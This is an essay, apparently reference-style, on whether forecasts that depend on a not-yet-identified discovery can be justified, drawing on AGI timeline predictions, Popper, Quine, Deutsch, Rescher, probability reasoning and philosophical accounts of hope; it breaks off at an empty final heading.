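# Forecasts that rely on an unknown breakthrough

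## What does it mean to expect a breakthrough nobody can yet describe?

Some forecasts can come true only if somebody first makes a discovery that nobody can yet describe. A forecaster may predict a drug that halts Alzheimer's disease, or a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, while admitting that no known method would produce it. A *breakthrough* is a discovery or invention that makes possible something existing methods cannot do. An *unidentified breakthrough* is one that people can describe only by what it would achieve, such as a drug that would halt Alzheimer's when nobody knows which molecule would do it.

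Forecasts that rely on an unknown breakthrough raise the question of whether a person can have good reason to expect the discovery or can only hope for it. The question often comes up in predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do roughly all human intellectual work. Some people who predict AGI within a few years say that important ideas are still missing, and some who think AGI is remote cite the same missing ideas as their reason.

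### The form of the reasoning

The reasoning has three steps:

1. A certain result needs a discovery that nobody has made.
2. Nobody knows what the discovery consists of.
3. Somebody will nevertheless make it by a certain date, and the result will follow.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, reasons this way. In February 2026 he put AGI five to eight years away, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), and listed what current systems lack. They plan poorly over long periods. They stop learning once their makers release them. Their abilities are also uneven, so a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can fail at elementary sums. Two months later he added better memory to the list and still saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's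 *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Every item on the list is an ability that a future system must have, and how to build those abilities is still an open question.

The date in the third step does not follow from the other two steps. A discovery that nobody can yet describe might arrive next month, next century or never. Anyone who names a date has to base it on something else, such as the pace of recent progress or the number of people working on the problem. A laboratory head may also know of unpublished methods. In that case, the breakthrough is unidentified only to outsiders, and the forecast is more ordinary.

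Forecasters usually state their confidence as a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out that people with different knowledge may assign different probabilities to the same event, so that no single value is correct for everybody. Probability theory does constrain how one person's credences fit together. If AGI cannot exist without a certain discovery, then:

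P(AGI by 2030) = P(discovery by 2030) × P(AGI by 2030, given the discovery by 2030)

Someone who thinks AGI requires a new discovery can't consistently be more confident in AGI by 2030 than in the discovery being made by then. If they give the discovery a 50% chance, and think there is a 60% chance that engineers would then build AGI in time, they should put AGI by 2030 at 30%.

Many forecasters start their estimates from a *base rate*, which is how often a kind of event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. An insurer pricing fire insurance for houses has thousands of such cases. Someone forecasting a discovery without precedent must first decide which earlier discoveries resemble it, and reasonable people may choose differently.

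### Occurrence, date and content

A forecaster may claim to know that somebody will make a discovery, when they will make it, or what it will be and how it will work. A forecaster can know one of these without knowing the others.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* describes a test Hassabis has proposed for AGI, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. A physicist in 1911 could see that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly over any distance, clashed with Einstein's earlier theory of special relativity, which allows no influence to travel faster than light, and so had some reason to expect that a new theory would one day resolve the clash. The physicist could only have guessed the year, and anyone able to write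 down the new theory's equations would already have had the theory. The philosopher Karl Popper built a general argument against predicting the growth of knowledge on this last point.

Still, a forecaster can know part of what a breakthrough will involve. At the same summit in New Delhi, Hassabis sketched a route to AGI that would combine the broad knowledge in large AI models such as Google's Gemini with the search techniques of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which looks ahead by simulating possible moves. Other researchers can learn from such a sketch roughly where to look, but not how to make a system that keeps learning.

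The expected date of a breakthrough can also change while the breakthrough itself stays unknown. By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The article attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Yet the unsolved problems it lists, which Hassabis had named in April, are continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, much the same as in February. News outlets disagree about his earlier figures, as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain, though its direction is clear. Hassabis was responding to evidence about the speed of the field, which can help date a breakthrough without showing what the missing ideas are.

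### Some discovery or other

To expect that some discovery or other will do a job is different from expecting a particular discovery to do it. English blurs the two, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, worked out the difference with the sentence "I want a sloop", a sloop being a small sailing boat. The speaker may have a certain boat in mind, perhaps one in the harbour with a price on it. Or the speaker may want "mere relief from slooplessness", so that any sloop would do. Quine called the sense with a particular boat in view *relational* and the other *notional*. Spelled out, they differ only in where the words "there is" stand:

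- Relational: there is a sloop such that I wish that I had it.
- Notional: I wish that there were a sloop that I had.

Belief works in the same way. Ralph may believe, as most people do, that there are spies, without believing that any particular person is a spy. Quine called the difference vast. Only the relational belief, which is about a particular person, would give Ralph somebody to report to the police.

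Applied to forecasts, the relational claim is that there is a particular idea the forecaster expects to solve the problem, while the notional claim is that the forecaster expects some idea or other to solve it. A forecast that relies on an unidentified breakthrough makes only the notional claim. The forecaster's inability to say which idea is therefore no objection to the forecast, just as a wish for a sloop isn't confused because the speaker can't say which sloop. But the forecaster still has to give a reason to think that a suitable idea exists and that somebody will find it in time. Quine thought his treatment would also apply to hope, and a person can indeed hope for some cure or other, or for one particular drug to succeed. His distinction is therefore separate from the one between hoping and expecting.

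An unidentified breakthrough may already exist on paper, as long as nobody has recognised it as the one that works. In another of Quine's examples, Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and takes him for a spy. He has also seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he regards as a pillar of the community. Ralph does not know that both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. A researcher can similarly expect "whatever will let machines learn continually" to turn up while dismissing a paper that in fact contains it. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) supposes that the leading AI laboratories already have various proposals for new *paradigms*, the basic approaches on which a research field builds.

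A forecast that leaves the solution unnamed is at least as probable as one that names it. Under what Tversky and Kahneman call the extension rule, an event that includes every way another could happen is at least as probable as the other. Suppose a forecaster gives one battery design a 10% chance of being the first to reach some target by 2035, a rival design 5%, and all the designs nobody has thought of 15% between them. The chance that some design gets there by 2035 is then 30%, and it can't be lower than the leading candidate's 10%. The 15% is the hard number to justify. The same rule applies to dates. "Somebody will do it eventually" is at least as probable as "somebody will do it by 2035", which is at least as probable as "somebody will do it by 2035 with this design".

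People often judge a specific forecast to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chance of certain events in the following year. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their answers had a geometric mean of 2.2%. The other half judged the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood with the same death toll, and their mean was 3.1%, although the first description covers every such flood and many others. Professionals made the same mistake. Among 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, those who considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave it 0.14%. Those who considered a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break gave 0.47%. A plausible cause makes an outcome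 easier to imagine, so a forecast that includes a mechanism can sound more credible than a vaguer forecast that is more likely to come true.

The rule has limits as a defence of vague forecasts. It only ranks the probabilities one person should give two claims on the same evidence, and both may be very low. Learning of a promising mechanism is also new evidence, which may justify more confidence both in that solution and in some solution being found. The rule also works against forecasts that require several discoveries. If AGI requires four independent advances, each with an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of getting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chance would be higher if one idea could close several gaps, which is hard to rule out without knowing what the ideas are.

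### Unfinished work and missing ideas

Many forecasts concern technologies that do not exist yet but require no new ideas. For example, engineers halfway through a long tunnel know what remains to dig and which machines will dig it, though they may finish late.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, use *grind* to mean applying labour and resources to a problem with confidence that these will reach the goal. A problem needs *insight* when hard work cannot solve it without new and unexpected ideas. They argue that grind is fairly predictable. Managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, at least when they are not directly involved in it. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in computing power, came from the efforts of a great many engineers averaging out.

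Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as their example of a problem that requires insight. It was still open when they wrote, and they asked how anyone would predict when mathematicians would settle it. A forecaster in 2014 might have been fairly confident that a proof or disproof would come one day but had little basis for naming the decade. They concluded that if building AGI is like solving such a problem, predictions of its date should have much wider error bars.

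They add that grind and insight differ in degree, and a single forecast can contain both. Hassabis has described the path to AGI as half *scaling* and half innovation, according to *Google DeepMind執行長：5到10年AGI將至、衝擊力將是工業革命10倍*, a report on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power and data with broadly the same methods. A forecaster can count chips, data and money for the scaling half but has nothing similar to count for the innovation half.

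Armstrong and colleagues warn against forecasting only the countable half of the work and treating the result as a forecast for the whole. A model that treats AGI as grind is the more accurate one only if somebody has made a good case that AGI needs no new insight. In 2014 they thought few people had made such a case, one exception being the proposal to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer.

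### How both camps on AGI use the reasoning

Much of the current disagreement is about *large language models* (LLMs), the AI systems behind today's chatbots and agents. LLMs learn from enormous amounts of text and are built with deep learning, in which engineers train networks of many layers of simple units. People who think that scaling LLMs will be enough for AGI don't expect to need an unidentified breakthrough. Those who think something is missing use the three-step reasoning, but they disagree about how long the missing piece will take to find.

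Hassabis is among those who expect the missing ideas soon. Others are more sceptical, including Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere. According to a May 2025 press article excerpted on Slashdot, these sceptics hold that human-level AI will require at least one big idea that nobody has had yet. They agree with Hassabis that a discovery is missing and that nobody can describe it, but they conclude from this that AGI is far away.

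The two camps can even work from the same list of gaps. In January 2026 Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the creativity to produce a new theory of physics. He said that current systems were nowhere near this and that AGI was five to ten years off. By late spring he was saying 2030, give or take a year. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) adopts the Davos definition and predicts that AGI will not arrive this decade, "exactly for the reasons that he laid out". Hassabis's own Davos range, based on the same reasons, began in 2031, so on those figures the two men hardly disagree, despite the heated exchange. The list of gaps cannot explain why Hassabis later moved to an earlier date and Marcus did not.

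Alexander describes a popular argument that LLMs can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and must be too distant to worry about. He rejects the last inference, and the dispute over it depends on how quickly new paradigms appear. Predicting that AGI will not arrive before 2040 is also a forecast about unidentified breakthroughs, because it implies that it is unlikely any route will succeed by then, including routes nobody has thought of. Proof that LLMs cannot become AGI would rule out one route, but forecasters would still have to estimate the probability that an unknown one succeeds.

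## Can a discovery be predicted before it is made?

In 1957, Karl Popper published the most famous version of the argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. If the argument covers every kind of prediction, a forecast that relies on an unidentified breakthrough is a logical mistake, and no evidence could support it.

### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking what he called *historicism*, the belief that history follows laws from which a theorist can work out what society will become. One of his main examples was Karl Marx, who held that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in the five steps that Popper gave in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

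1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails, since it needs such a science.

Steps 1 and 2 are the premises. Few people would dispute step 1, given what the discovery of antibiotics alone has done. McDonough illustrates the move to step 3 with the economist Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would outrun its food supply and starve. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not account for what people would later learn about growing food and managing land.

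The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's short defence of it: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Suppose a chemist can show on Monday what structure a molecule has, and colleagues were going to work it out on Friday. The chemist already knows the structure, so there is nothing left to discover on Friday.

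Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He said he had a proper one, which he published only in 1982, showing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose a computer will finish a long calculation on Friday, and someone asks it on Monday what the answer will be. To reply with certainty, it must complete the calculation, or an equivalent one, by Monday, and then the answer is no longer a future result. If it can't work that fast, its answer comes too late to be a prediction. A second computer could forecast the first one's answer, but nobody could forecast the second one's. Popper applied the same reasoning to whole communities of scientists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

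People can know that they will get a result, or even when, although the proof rules out knowing the result itself in advance. Someone who has forgotten the code of a three-digit bicycle lock can try all 1,000 codes. At five seconds each, that takes about 83 minutes, so the owner can be sure of finding the code within an hour and a half without yet knowing what it is. Breakthroughs are rarely this easy to schedule, because nobody has a complete list of possible solutions to work through.

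Popper said that the argument ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge might influence them. Economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. He called a statement of the form "if X happens, Y will happen" a conditional prediction, and a bare "Y will happen" a prophecy. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human society is neither. By this standard, "somebody will cure Alzheimer's disease by 2040" is a prophecy. Adding "if funding continues" would not help much, because the cure would still depend on new knowledge.

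Popper also warned against mistaking a trend for a law. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Chemists found new classes of antibiotics in quick succession in the 1940s and 1950s, and anyone who projected that pace forward would have expected far more new classes than chemists found in later decades. Popper did not deny that trends exist or that watching them is useful, but he thought a trend needed explaining before anyone could base a forecast on it.

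### The wheel and the new planet

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first speaker describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because describing it amounted to inventing it.

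Virmajoki (2023), in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, quotes the principle behind the story. Nobody can predict a discovery that consists essentially in working out a radically new concept, because stating the prediction would require the concept. MacIntyre's claim is narrower than Popper's because it doesn't cover the many breakthroughs that need no new concept. For example, researchers may discover that a compound chemists have had for years halts a disease.

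Virmajoki reports a second version of the argument, based on justification instead of concepts, that would cover such cases, and credits a similar one to the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro. Suppose a theory implies a surprising fact that scientists do not yet believe. Because they do not believe the fact, they cannot have enough reason to believe the theory, so they have no basis for predicting that anyone will discover the fact. They may accept the theory once they have observed the fact, but by then the discovery has already been made.

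The discovery of Neptune is a good test of this version. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's physics predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated that the pull of an unseen planet would explain the difference, and worked out where that planet should be. In 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin looked for the planet and found it near the calculated position. Adams and Le Verrier had predicted both that there would be a discovery and what it would be.

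A defender of the philosopher's argument could reply that Adams and Le Verrier had already discovered Neptune by calculation, and Galle only confirmed it. But this reply depends on how much justification a discovery needs. Scientists usually want very strong evidence before they accept a new planet, whereas a forecaster may need only enough to think the planet more likely than not to exist. With evidence between those two levels, a forecaster can reasonably expect a discovery that nobody has yet made. The argument works only if expecting a result takes as much evidence as establishing it.

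Astronomers could say what they expected to find before they discovered Neptune, so it was not an unidentified breakthrough. The wheel story is closer to one, because its forecaster starts with no concept of the solution.

### Is the key premise true only by definition?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper gets his result from a definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later but lack now, then nobody has it now. The article compares this to a professor who tells students that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's logic does not show that people will learn anything new.

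The objection is correct but barely weakens Popper's argument, because he stated it conditionally, for the case in which knowledge does grow, and the article's writer would happily bet that it will. A more serious problem is how much Popper's premise covers. The article mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build a set. They were making what Quine called a notional claim, that people would find some idea or other that worked.

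Popper's contradiction arises only for a relational claim, which is about a particular idea. If a forecaster knows that people will find that a particular idea works, the forecaster can infer that it does work and so already has the answer. A notional claim says only that some idea will be found to work, without identifying which one. The forecaster therefore cannot make the same inference, and Popper's argument does not rule out forecasts of unidentified breakthroughs.

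The article also objects to step 3. Even if people cannot foresee every important development, they may foresee some. New knowledge would matter only if it affected the particular event in question in a way that could change the forecast. Nobody in 1957 could have listed the discoveries of the next fifty years, but a forecaster could still have predicted that people would be growing wheat in 2007.

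### Deutsch's stronger claim

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing and a follower of Popper, makes a stronger claim. Zender's *The Unknowable Future* quotes him as saying that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens. This would rule out even forecasts that don't specify what the discovery will be. Giving a cure for Alzheimer's by 2040 a 30% chance would be the same mistake as announcing the cure's chemical formula.

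In the interview *Against Bayesianism*, Walker asked Deutsch whether probabilities could help people decide which threats to civilisation to tackle first. Deutsch said that they generally could not, unless they followed from a good explanation. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years because they understand how those rocks move. He thinks they have no such basis for objects from the far edge of the solar system or beyond. Russian roulette is a simpler case, because the mechanism of a gun with one bullet in six chambers gives a chance of one in six. A research field has no known mechanism from which to calculate the chance of a discovery.

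Deutsch's argument differs from Popper's and does not follow from it. Popper's contradiction arises only if the forecaster already knows the content of the discovery. A forecaster can have 30% credence that somebody will find a cure without knowing what the cure is. Deutsch also needs the premise that a probability is worthless unless it comes from an explanation of the process behind the event.

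Taken literally, his claim is also too strong. Mathematicians will almost certainly prove at least one new theorem next month. That outcome depends entirely on new knowledge, yet its probability is clearly close to one. Popper contrasted clocks, which run predictably, with clouds, which don't, and thought the world was more like a cloud. But weather forecasters estimate the probability of cloud cover every day without tracking each droplet.

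Deutsch makes similar judgements himself. He told Walker that people might one day learn how to move Mars, so even its orbit depends on future knowledge. He still thinks astronomers can predict the orbit, because moving the planet would take extreme changes in the human condition. He is using an explanation to judge how far new knowledge is likely to reach. If an explanation can support a prediction that people won't move Mars soon, another might support a prediction that they will soon solve some easier problem.

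Deutsch's stories about optimism raise the same difficulty. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he retells the story of a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. Within the year the king might die, the horse might die, or the prisoner might think of a way to escape. Deutsch remarks that even if each possibility is unlikely, only one has to come true. This remark makes sense only as reasoning about probability. If the prisoner had twenty independent ways out, each with a 3% chance, his chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

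The chapter also discusses the Moon landing. In 1962 President Kennedy said the rocket would need metal alloys that nobody had yet invented. Deutsch says rational people could still expect that the mission could succeed, and that this expectation "was not a judgement of probability". He also says Kennedy believed the mission *would* succeed. Anyone who believes that something will happen, and not just that it could, must at least think it more likely than not. Deutsch is right that people can have good reasons to attempt a project before anyone can calculate its chances, but this does not show that they have no view about those chances.

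A commenter on the online forum LessWrong imagined forcing someone to bet on an event while letting them choose the side. The comment was a reply to *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a summary of a talk Deutsch gave in March 2011. Suppose one side of the bet pays £90 if a cure for Alzheimer's arrives by 2040, and the other pays £10 if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about the expected payout and is indifferent between the two sides is treating the cure as having a 10% chance, because 0.1 × £90 equals 0.9 × £10. Changing the payouts until the person is indifferent will reveal some credence.

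The bet shows that people can have credences about discoveries, but not that those credences are accurate. Deutsch could accept that a person forced to bet will pick a side, and say that the choice reflects only a feeling. Much of his position still holds in this weaker form. A probability with no explanation or track record behind it may be no better than a guess, and even the person closest to a discovery can misjudge it. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on repairing his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when the missing idea came to him. Whether forecasters can do better than guess depends on their methods and how well those methods have worked.

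In the 2011 talk, Deutsch argued that attempts to foresee the unknowable lean towards pessimism, because people can picture the problems ahead but not the solutions that nobody has thought of. A second commenter replied that anyone who knew this could correct for it by setting aside some probability for a solution that nobody can yet describe. If the bias is real, forecasters have a reason to expect unidentified breakthroughs more often than they do.

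### Less detail, more security

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher accepts most of what Popper and MacIntyre say about content. Scientists of the past could not have understood many later discoveries, let alone made them. People in antiquity owned swords without knowing that the metal contained carbon or conducted electricity, because they had neither concept. Rescher adds that people can't foresee all the questions future scientists will ask, since many arise from answers that nobody has yet. But he sees no inherent problem in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, even though they cannot know its nature beforehand.

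Rescher connects this with a general trade-off between detail and security. A person looking at a tree may estimate that it is about 25 feet tall. They can be quite sure it is between 20 and 30 feet, virtually certain it is between 15 and 35 feet, and completely sure it is between one inch and 100 yards. The same trade-off applies to forecasts of science. Rescher is confident that future science will predict and control nature better than present science does, but says nobody can know how.

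The trade-off follows from Tversky and Kahneman's extension rule, but Rescher's tree also shows the drawback of vagueness. Nobody could choose a ladder knowing only that the tree is between an inch and 100 yards tall. "Medicine will improve" is a very safe forecast, but it gives an Alzheimer's patient no reason to expect a treatment in time. A useful forecast has to omit details of how the solution works but keep the details people need to make decisions, usually what it will achieve and roughly when.

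Rescher also points out that the timing of a discovery is hard to predict because nobody knows the total amount of knowledge there is to find. Geologists can estimate how much gold or oil remains to be found because they know the size of the Earth, but researchers have no such total from which to work out what fraction of knowledge is left. They may know that they have solved four of a problem's known difficulties without knowing whether one more remains or fifty.

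Virmajoki replies that the impossibility arguments concentrate on the exact results of science, when people need to know many other things about its future. His example is fusion power, the attempt to generate electricity by joining atomic nuclei as the Sun does. Governments pay for expensive fusion experiments without being able to predict the outcome. They need only a good chance that the experiments will reveal whether fusion can be commercially useful.

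This is a sound reason to fund research, but it isn't enough to support a breakthrough forecast. The experiments may well give an answer, but the answer they give might be that fusion will never be profitable. Virmajoki also suggests drawing up many scenarios of how science might change. These can help a government prepare for several futures, but they don't show which one is likely. He would not count this as a failure, because he thinks the study of the future should aim more at understanding than at predicting particular events.

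### What the Stone Age forecaster could have said

MacIntyre's forecaster went wrong by naming the wheel. Suppose the forecaster had instead said, "One day somebody will find a way to move heavy loads with less effort." Anyone in the Old Stone Age could have understood this, because people knew what loads were and how tiring it was to drag them. The forecast describes the invention by what it would achieve, as "a drug that halts Alzheimer's disease" does, so the forecaster can make it without inventing anything.

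A forecast that people will find an easier way to move heavy loads is safer than a forecast that they will invent the wheel, because a sledge, a raft or a tame ox would also make it true. But the forecaster would still need reasons to believe it, and people's desire for lighter work is not a reason to think they will find a way to get it.

One reason could be that the effort of moving a load varies. The same carcass slides more easily over snow or wet mud than over dry ground, and a round log rolls where a square stone sticks. These observations suggest that the difficulty depends on how people move the load as well as on its weight, so there may be room for improvement. The forecaster would also need some reason to think that people will find the improvement. It would help to know that many groups move heavy things, try different ways of doing it, and copy what works. If the elders remember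 that their grandparents carried loads that people now drag on hides, at least one such improvement has already happened.

All this might justify "one day", but not "within ten years". To set a date, the forecaster would need to know how often such improvements come, and in the Old Stone Age many generations could pass without one. Archaeologists date the earliest known wheeled vehicles to the fourth millennium BCE, thousands of years after the Old Stone Age ended. MacIntyre's forecaster therefore predicted the wheel far too early, even with a complete description of it.

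Having the concept of an invention is not always enough to benefit from it. Potters in ancient Mexico made small animal figures that rolled on wheels, but people there did not use carts, probably in part because they had no large animals to pull them. Describing a wheel may amount to inventing it in MacIntyre's sense, but moving loads with less effort also takes a hub that turns freely, reasonably flat ground and something to do the pulling.

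People can predict an unidentified breakthrough by its function only when they can already say what they want. Stone Age people could have predicted a way to stop wounds from going bad, although they knew nothing about bacteria. They could not have predicted that people would measure the half-life of californium, one of Rescher's examples, because that goal makes no sense without modern physics. People can already say what they want from an Alzheimer's drug and, at least roughly, from AGI.

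### Philosophers who predict unknown theories

Philosophers of science also make forecasts of this kind. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned, such as the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. The *pessimistic induction* is the argument, based on cases like these, that scientists will probably abandon many of today's successful theories too, though nobody who accepts it can describe the replacements.

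Kyle Stanford developed a related argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He found that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported about as well as their own theories, and that later scientists accepted. Much of his evidence came from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. He concluded that some present theories probably have good alternatives that nobody has conceived of, and that he therefore could not name.

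According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on scientific revolutions, Thomas Kuhn, the historian who made the word "paradigm" famous, expected revolutions to continue without end and saw no reason to think they would get smaller as a science matured. The article raises the possibility that revolutions resemble earthquakes, which become rarer with size in a regular proportion. There might, for example, be one very large revolution for every ten of the next size down. This is only a suggestion so far, but if historians could confirm such a pattern, they could estimate how often to expect a major upheaval in physics without knowing what it would overturn.

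Many philosophers reject the pessimistic induction on the grounds that Laudan's examples come from immature sciences, or that later theories keep the successful parts of earlier ones. Einstein's theory, for instance, gives almost the same results as Newton's at everyday speeds. Both objections are about whether past theories are a good guide to present ones, which people can settle only by looking at the evidence. Philosophers do not usually object that the induction contradicts itself.

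Popper and Deutsch would object for a different reason. Both reject induction, the practice of treating past cases as support for a claim about future ones. Deutsch told Walker that the future is never like the past. Anyone who agrees will not be persuaded by a list of abandoned theories or a list of past breakthroughs. But rejecting induction is much more controversial than the separate claim that nobody can know today what people will learn only tomorrow. Even Deutsch allows predictions based on good explanations, so a forecaster could try to persuade him by explaining why a problem is soluble and why people are likely to solve it.

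Stanford's conclusion is also weaker than a breakthrough forecast in one respect. He argues that unconceived alternatives exist, but not that anyone will find them, and a good one could go unnoticed for centuries.

### What the impossibility argument rules out

The argument does rule out predicting how an unidentified breakthrough will work, or predicting anything that depends on how it works. Someone may have grounds to expect an Alzheimer's drug by 2040 but not to say that it will be a cheap pill with mild side effects, because those properties would depend on the molecule.

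Predicting the effects of a breakthrough is risky for the same reason, even for someone who knows the breakthrough is coming. Deutsch imagines a forecaster in 1900 who learns by magic that nuclear power is coming. The forecaster might have concluded that people would burn much less coal and oil, so carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. This would have been wrong, partly because the forecaster could not have foreseen an environmental movement that turned against nuclear power.

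The argument also applies to people who are sure that no breakthrough will come. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that scientists had discovered the most important fundamental laws of physics, and that the chance of new discoveries replacing them was "exceedingly remote". Relativity and quantum theory followed within a few decades. Michelson could not have described either theory, but his prediction required him to judge how likely such theories were. Similarly, anyone who forecasts that nobody will cure Alzheimer's by 2040 has to judge how likely a cure is without being able to describe it.

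Popper's logic forbids neither that forecast nor its opposite, so the choice between them depends on the evidence.

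## How does expecting a breakthrough differ from hoping for one?

People often hope for things they do not expect. Most philosophers who have studied hope agree that a person needs to believe very little about an outcome to hope for it.

Philosophers usually start from the *standard account*, on which hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible but not certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on hope quotes two early versions. In 1963 R. S. Downie wrote that the outcome must be physically possible, not just free of contradiction. In 1969 J. P. Day required only that the person wish for the outcome and give it some probability, "however small". Both versions allow hope for extremely improbable things, as do nearly all later ones.

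To support a forecast, an expectation needs a high enough credence and enough evidence, but the forecaster doesn't have to want the breakthrough. Some people who expect AGI soon are afraid of it. A person can also hope for and expect the same thing, as a well-prepared student may hope and expect to pass an exam. Dentsoras (2026) objects that Day and Downie's conditions for hope are so loose that they count expectation as a kind of hope. That may be a flaw in a definition of hope, but it matters little to a forecaster, who needs to know whether a particular hope is well enough supported to be an expectation too.

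Perhaps nobody knows whether an unidentified breakthrough is possible. The philosopher Andy Mueller holds that people cannot rationally hope for something they know will not happen. Anyone who knows that energy is conserved therefore can't rationally hope for a perpetual motion machine. No known law of nature forbids a drug that halts Alzheimer's disease, so the same argument doesn't rule out hoping for one. Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale add that a rational hope needs some minimum probability. But that minimum could be high enough to rule out idle hopes and still be far lower than the probability a forecast needs.

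### Acting on a hope

Many philosophers think the standard account leaves something out. Adrienne Martin describes two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, in an early trial of an experimental drug. Both badly want to be cured and know that the drug has less than a 1% chance of working. Bess is sustained by the hope that she will be the one in a hundred, while Alan thinks mostly about how slim his chances are. Their desires and credences are the same, so something else must explain the difference between them.

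Philip Pettit argues that a person with a substantial hope acts as if the outcome will happen, or has a good chance of happening, without believing it. Bess, for example, might book a holiday for next summer. He compares this with precaution, in which people act as if a feared outcome will happen. A family may keep a week's supply of water in the cellar without believing that the mains will fail.

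Martin replies that hopeful people don't usually think they are acting as if their chances were better. They take the chances as they are and judge them good enough to try. In Martin's account, Bess treats a 1% chance as permission to make plans and daydream about recovery, and her wish to recover as a reason to do so. Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale object that this makes hope too reflective, because people sometimes go on hoping when they think they shouldn't.

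On either account, hoping for a breakthrough can change what a person does without making them think it more likely. A chemist may spend ten years searching for an Alzheimer's drug while putting the chance of success at 5%. Colleagues who see the chemist working every weekend learn how much the drug matters to the chemist, but very little about how likely the search is to succeed.

Schopenhauer complained in the nineteenth century that hope makes what people wish for look probable. If he was right, the chemist's 5% credence may rise over the years without any new results, and the chemist may not notice.

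Jack Kwong has proposed another amendment, which requires a hopeful person to be able to see a way for the outcome to come about and to regard it as a genuine possibility. This seems to make unidentified breakthroughs hard to hope for, since nobody can describe how they would work. But a patient can at least picture many laboratories testing many compounds until one succeeds. Whether such a rough picture is enough depends on how much detail Kwong's condition requires.

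### Accepting a premise without believing it

Around 1990 the philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman distinguished believing a proposition from *accepting* it. For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. A defence lawyer may privately believe that a client is guilty but accept that the client is innocent and build the case on that premise. People can choose what to accept, which they usually can't do with beliefs.

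Bratman added that what a person reasonably accepts can vary with the situation, while their beliefs should not. Suppose someone thinks a chair and a tall ladder are equally likely to be sound. They sit on the chair without checking it but inspect the ladder before climbing, because a fall would be much worse. They take the chair's soundness for granted but not the ladder's, although they are equally confident in both.

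Planners often act as if a breakthrough will come without expecting it to. A health ministry might train nurses on the premise that an Alzheimer's drug will arrive by 2035, because patients would lose years of treatment if the drug came and nobody could administer it. The ministry's own scientists might put the chance at 30%. The plan and the estimate are consistent, as long as nobody later cites the plan as evidence that the drug is coming.

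### A lottery ticket and a missing idea

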